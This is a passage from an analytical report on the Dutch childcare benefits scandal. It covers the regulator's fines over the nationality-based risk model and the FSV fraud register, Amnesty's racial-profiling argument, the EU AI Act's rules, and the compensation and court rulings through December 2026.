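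The AP chose the maximum amounts for several reasons. Parents depended on the benefit and could not realistically refuse to hand over their data. The violations were systematic and lasted for years, and the office had kept the second nationalities despite the 2012 advice. The AP also counted the incorrect answers of July 2017 heavily against the Tax Administration, because they had misled investigators and delayed their work. It did not establish whether the director-general knew the answers were wrong.

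The AP estimated that the violations had affected hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly more than a million, "to a greater or lesser degree". Much of this range comes from the 1.4 million people with dual nationality in the office's system. For most of them, the only known effect was that the system held an entry it should not have. The AP also wrote that the use of nationality increased applicants' risk of being wrongly treated as fraudsters. It did not calculate how many parents' debts began with one of the three practices.

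The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), Alexandra van Huffelen, responded for the government in a letter to parliament on 7 December 2021, the day the decision became public. She apologised again to the parents, called the fine very painful and said she would not contest it. She hoped to pay it before the end of the year.

One objection to the fine is that the ministry pays it with public money and the state collects it, so neither the responsible officials nor the parents notice any difference. The amount was also small for an office that had received €25 million a year for extra supervision under its "fraud business case". An order to stop would have achieved little either, since all three practices had ended and the office had not used the model since July 2020. The parents did gain an official finding of discrimination, which the government accepted.

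### The second fine, over FSV

On 7 April 2022 the AP fined the minister another €3.7 million over FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*), the register of fraud signals. The Tax Administration used it for both taxes and benefits from 4 November 2013 to 27 February 2020, so most of the people in it may have had no connection to childcare benefit.

FSV contained proven cases of fraud, suspicions and requests for information from other authorities. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), it held more than 540,000 signals about at least 244,273 private individuals and 30,000 business owners, including hundreds of minors. Some entries included data on health, nationality or criminal matters. Staff consulted the register when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications, and when they considered fines for people with debts. They also used it to develop risk models, although the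 AP did not say whether the childcare benefit model was one of them. The Tax Administration passed some of the data on to other public bodies and to private parties.

The AP found six violations:

- The Tax Administration had no legal basis for the register. Its general powers to collect data in individual cases did not cover a permanent collection on this scale.
- It had not defined clearly what the register was for.
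- Some entries were wrong or out of date, and it had not done enough to correct or delete them.
- It kept data for longer than its own retention period allowed.
- It did not properly restrict who could open the register, or log and check who had done so.
- It involved its internal data protection officer too late, and inadequately, in assessing the register's privacy risks.

The minister accepted these findings as well. By the time of the decision, the Tax Administration had written to about 200,000 people to tell them they had been in FSV, and had told about half of them why.

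## Amnesty's charge of racial profiling and what has been done since

The AP concluded that the benefits office had discriminated by nationality. Amnesty International went further, calling the use of the risk classification model racial profiling. Its report, *Xenophobic Machines*, came out in October 2021, a month before the AP set its first fine.

Amnesty worked from the AP's 2020 report, documents that ministers and parliament had released, and records of debates, and compared what it found with international human rights law. It did not test the model itself, so the facts about the model come largely from the AP, and Amnesty's own contribution is a legal argument. It sent its findings to the caretaker prime minister. The government replied in August 2021, Amnesty changed some of its conclusions, and two more replies followed in September. Amnesty called the model "a small but important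 and underreported aspect" of the scandal and did not claim that all the harm came from discrimination.

### From citizenship to ethnicity

The argument runs as follows:

1. The model gave applicants without Dutch citizenship a higher risk score, so it treated people differently by nationality even when they were equally entitled to the benefit.
2. A state may consider nationality when it decides who is entitled to support, because it may require a sufficiently close tie to the country. That reason disappears when it looks for mistakes or fraud, where nationality serves as a sign of how someone is likely to behave.
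3. Nationality is part of ethnicity. The Court of Justice of the EU has described ethnic groups as marked by common nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions.
4. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination defines racial profiling as relying "to any degree" on race, descent or national or ethnic origin when choosing whom to investigate. The model did this, whether or not any employee intended it.

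The committee's definition of racial profiling covers the police and other law enforcement officials, but the Tax Administration described the model as supervision, meant to catch incorrect applications. In response, Amnesty cited the Tax Administration's 2016 policy documents, which listed early detection of abuse and fraud as one of the aims of supervision.

The third step is the weakest. In the definition Amnesty cites, nationality is one of several features that together mark an ethnic group. In 2017 the same court ruled that a person's country of birth alone is not enough to presume that they belong to an ethnic group. The citizenship indicator was even cruder, since it treated all foreign nationalities alike and gave a Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent no extra points. In February 2021 the International Court of Justice also held that "national origin" in the UN convention against racial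 discrimination does not include current nationality, although the UN committee reads the convention more broadly.

In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared parents of foreign and Dutch origin. Its findings support a presumption of indirect discrimination without equating nationality with ethnicity. But the result for the model reflects all the indicators together, so it is better evidence against the model as a whole than against the citizenship indicator.

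Amnesty also noted that staff had called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". People from the Dutch Caribbean are generally Dutch citizens, so the citizenship indicator would not have raised their scores. The remark is evidence of prejudice about origin among the people who chose targets by hand, but it is little evidence about the model.

### The government's replies

In August 2021 the government argued that the model had considered citizenship but that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that scoring people on Dutch citizenship is scoring them on nationality, even if the model does not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Amnesty was right about this. The AP had already treated the citizenship indicator as a use of nationality, and the minister had admitted the violation a year earlier.

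The government also pointed out that the AP had not found that employees stopped anyone's benefit because of nationality after the model had selected them. Amnesty called this point moot because the selection itself was the unequal treatment. The AP's own test for unequal treatment likewise required only a greater chance of a manual check. The government's point does matter for estimating how much money parents lost because of the indicator, which Amnesty's legal analysis did not measure.

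The government stated its position on race before Amnesty's report appeared. In January 2021, members of parliament asked the state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, how "institutional bias", the term Donner's committee had used, differed from institutional racism. She answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2021) that bias means judging with a prejudice, which may or may not concern race, while racism means making an unjustified distinction by race. She wrote in one answer that the AP had found discrimination, but not on grounds of ethnicity or race, and in the next that racial discrimination could not be established. The second statement is weaker because it leaves open the possibility that racial discrimination occurred. When asked whether she acknowledged institutional racism, she did not answer yes or no.

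In May 2022, after investigations into FSV, a new cabinet acknowledged that there had been institutional racism at the Tax Administration. By this it meant rules and working methods that lead to structural inequality between people of different origins, even without racist intent.

This brought the two sides closer, but the acknowledgement arose from the register, not the model. Both accept that the citizenship indicator discriminated by nationality, but they still dispute whether it also discriminated by race. The distinction matters in practice because Dutch equal treatment law specifically bans distinctions by race in social security, and parents can complain to the Institute under that ban.

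### Was it a black box?

Amnesty also argued that the model was a self-learning black box. Employees did not know why an application had scored high, so they could not explain it to the parents. Parents could not find out what had counted against them and so could not contest their selection. Amnesty considered this a breach of the right to an effective remedy.

The effect on parents is well documented, but "black box" wrongly suggests that the model was too complicated to understand. Anyone with the scorecard could have worked out a score by hand, and the obstacle was the office's secrecy. The algorithm also apparently changed only when staff retrained it, although Amnesty describes it as changing "independently and autonomously".

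Amnesty asked the government not to use black boxes in high-risk areas such as benefit fraud, and to ban self-learning algorithms "at the point of deployment" for decisions with serious effects on people. That ban might not cover a model that staff retrain between uses. Amnesty also asked for a duty to tell parents why they were selected, even where a human takes the final decision. This would have helped parents more directly.

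### Rules for government algorithms since 2021

Amnesty demanded a legally binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them in risk scores used to find suspects. The Netherlands has no such general ban. The GDPR prohibits most processing of data on ethnic origin, but that rule does not cover nationality, so whether nationality may be used still depends on the tests of necessity and fairness that the AP applied. In February 2023, in a case that Amnesty had helped to bring and that did not concern benefits, the Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled that the border police may not use ethnicity to select travellers for checks.

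Most of the other demands have a counterpart in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency could argue that a model that only picks applications for a manual check does none of these things. The Act also exempts some systems that only perform preparatory tasks, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and the AP classed the Dutch model as profiling.

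The Act does not ban black boxes or self-learning systems in this area, but a high-risk system must be clear enough for its users to interpret the output, and people must be able to oversee and overrule it. Developers must examine the training data for bias. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also limit the risk that biased results become input for later ones. This risk arose in the Dutch model when outcomes from CAF cases became training examples. Authorities must tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

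The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, but participation was voluntary. The AI Act requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk AI systems in an EU database. This falls short of the detailed information Amnesty asked for about all algorithmic decision-making in the public sector. Many simple scoring rules do not have to be registered because they are not AI or not high-risk under the Act.

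The government had a method for human rights assessments in July 2021, three months before *Xenophobic Machines* was published, but did not require anyone to use it. In 2022 the Tweede Kamer passed a motion asking for a mandatory assessment before the government uses algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The AI Act now requires public bodies that deploy high-risk systems to complete one before first use and update it when circumstances change. Amnesty also wanted assessments during design and development, when it is easiest to drop an indicator.

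In January 2023 the AP set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The department brings regulators together and reports on risks, but it did not give the AP new powers to punish. The AI Act adds supervisors who can investigate high-risk systems and gives human rights bodies access to the systems' documentation. Oversight is still split among several authorities, and Amnesty had blamed fragmented oversight for the failure to stop the model.

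The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems. The original text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change a system's design before then.

The benefits office made changes sooner. It took the model out of use in 2020 and removed nationality from its risk system. According to the written answers of January 2021, staff investigating organised abuse could no longer request information on nationality. The office, now a separate agency called Dienst Toeslagen, receives monthly figures from childcare providers and can alert parents whose own figures differ. These checks use facts that determine the amount of the benefit, and they can reach a family before a large debt builds up.

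### The €30,000 minimum

In December 2020 the state secretary announced that every parent wrongly accused of fraud would receive at least €30,000. The flat amount was meant to spare parents a long calculation of their losses. A family told to repay €9,600 could receive more than three times that sum, but parents who had lost their home would have to claim any further losses separately. By June 2021, according to Amnesty, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least €30,000.

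Amnesty objected that the scheme offered no redress for discrimination. Parents receive the same minimum payment whether or not nationality played a part in their selection. The recovery law (*Wet hersteloperatie toeslagen*) provides a separate payment for parents whom the tax authority wrongly labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence, but none for discrimination.

Almost 70,000 parents had applied by the time applications closed at the end of 2023. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, so the minimum payments alone came to at least €1.2 billion. Nearly all applicants have now had their cases fully assessed, according to the letter introducing the latest progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), on 1848.nl.

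The delay now affects compensation for actual damage above the minimum. About 16,000 parents were waiting for a decision on this, according to *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), a summary by the Council of State (Raad van State) of two rulings of 2 December. In mid-August the agency was working on only 2,770 of these claims.

Most parents choose between two routes to compensation. They can tell their story to Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation started by Princess Laurentien that uses it to work out an amount, or they can enter their losses in an online portal, MijnHerstel. Four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long as the portal, which can produce an offer within a month (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026).

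Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now responsible, urged the office to compensate the CAF 11 parents in 2017, when she was its legal coordinator. In September 2026 she announced a taskforce to speed up the work, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to reach at least 675 for everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027.

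Parents can do little to force a decision. A court normally sets a new deadline for a late authority and a penalty for each day it overruns. The Council of State kept the two-week statutory deadline, which it knew to be unrealistic, because the agency could not say how long claims generally take. It also set the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027, reasoning that a penalty would not produce faster decisions and could slow them down. It acknowledged that this is hard to reconcile with parents' right to effective legal protection.

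### Were all recognised parents victims?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry of finance had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. NRC got the figure from seven people closely involved in the assessments and also saw internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Senior civil servants and the responsible politicians ignored years of warnings from officials, so real victims had to wait longer.

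The ministry did not explicitly deny this. It replied that it could not draw a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file, as Hart van Nederland reported in *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The cabinet had no plans to reassess every file or reclaim any money, and the parents concerned may still claim compensation for further damage.

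At €30,000 each, wrongly recognising 20,000 parents would have cost at least €600 million. Those parents would make up almost half of all recognised parents, leaving a number close to the usual figure of 26,000 wrongly accused. This makes NRC's figure of 20,000 plausible, but it is an estimate by insiders, not a count. If it is roughly right, statistics about recognised victims, such as the share born abroad, also include many people whom the office had not wronged.

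### The rulings of 25 November 2026

On 25 November the District Court of The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. The benefits office had reclaimed large sums from their mother for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, partly by withholding her other benefits. The state had accepted liability towards her, but argued that this did not entitle her children to damages and that they had already received a payment under the scheme for children.

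The court partly agreed, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The rules the office had broken when it reclaimed the benefit protect the parent who applied for it, so the children could not rely on them. But the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires the government to consider children's interests in its decisions. The office could have foreseen that eight years of reclaims would push the family into serious financial trouble, and it had not considered the children enough. It had therefore breached an unwritten duty of care towards them.

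This was an interim judgment (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). The court still has to determine the damage and has urged the parties to settle. It stressed that the case was exceptional because of the size and duration of the reclaims, so other children cannot simply rely on the result. The court's reasoning concerns the reclaims and their consequences, and would also apply to a family that the model had never selected.

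On the same day, the Council of State ruled in the case of a mother who had been refused a payment for the intent or gross negligence label. Dienst Toeslagen had told her that its systems contained no sign that she had ever had the label, and she objected that she could not check this. According to the Council's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie* (2026), the agency does not have to hand over its whole debt collection file. But if it once refused a parent a personal payment plan for a reason other than the label, or put them on the standard plan, it must provide the documents about that. If it finds nothing, it must explain how it searched and in which systems. The agency has ten weeks to make a new decision in her case, after which the Council will give a final ruling.

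On 3 December three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, put questions to the state secretary about both rulings (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

The cabinet also submitted a bill to parliament in October 2026 to amend the recovery law. It would set out the steps and deadlines for municipal help to victims and give parents abroad the same conditions as those in the Netherlands, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026). Victims would have to ask for municipal help by 31 August 2027, according to *Toeslagenaffaire* (DDS, 2026).
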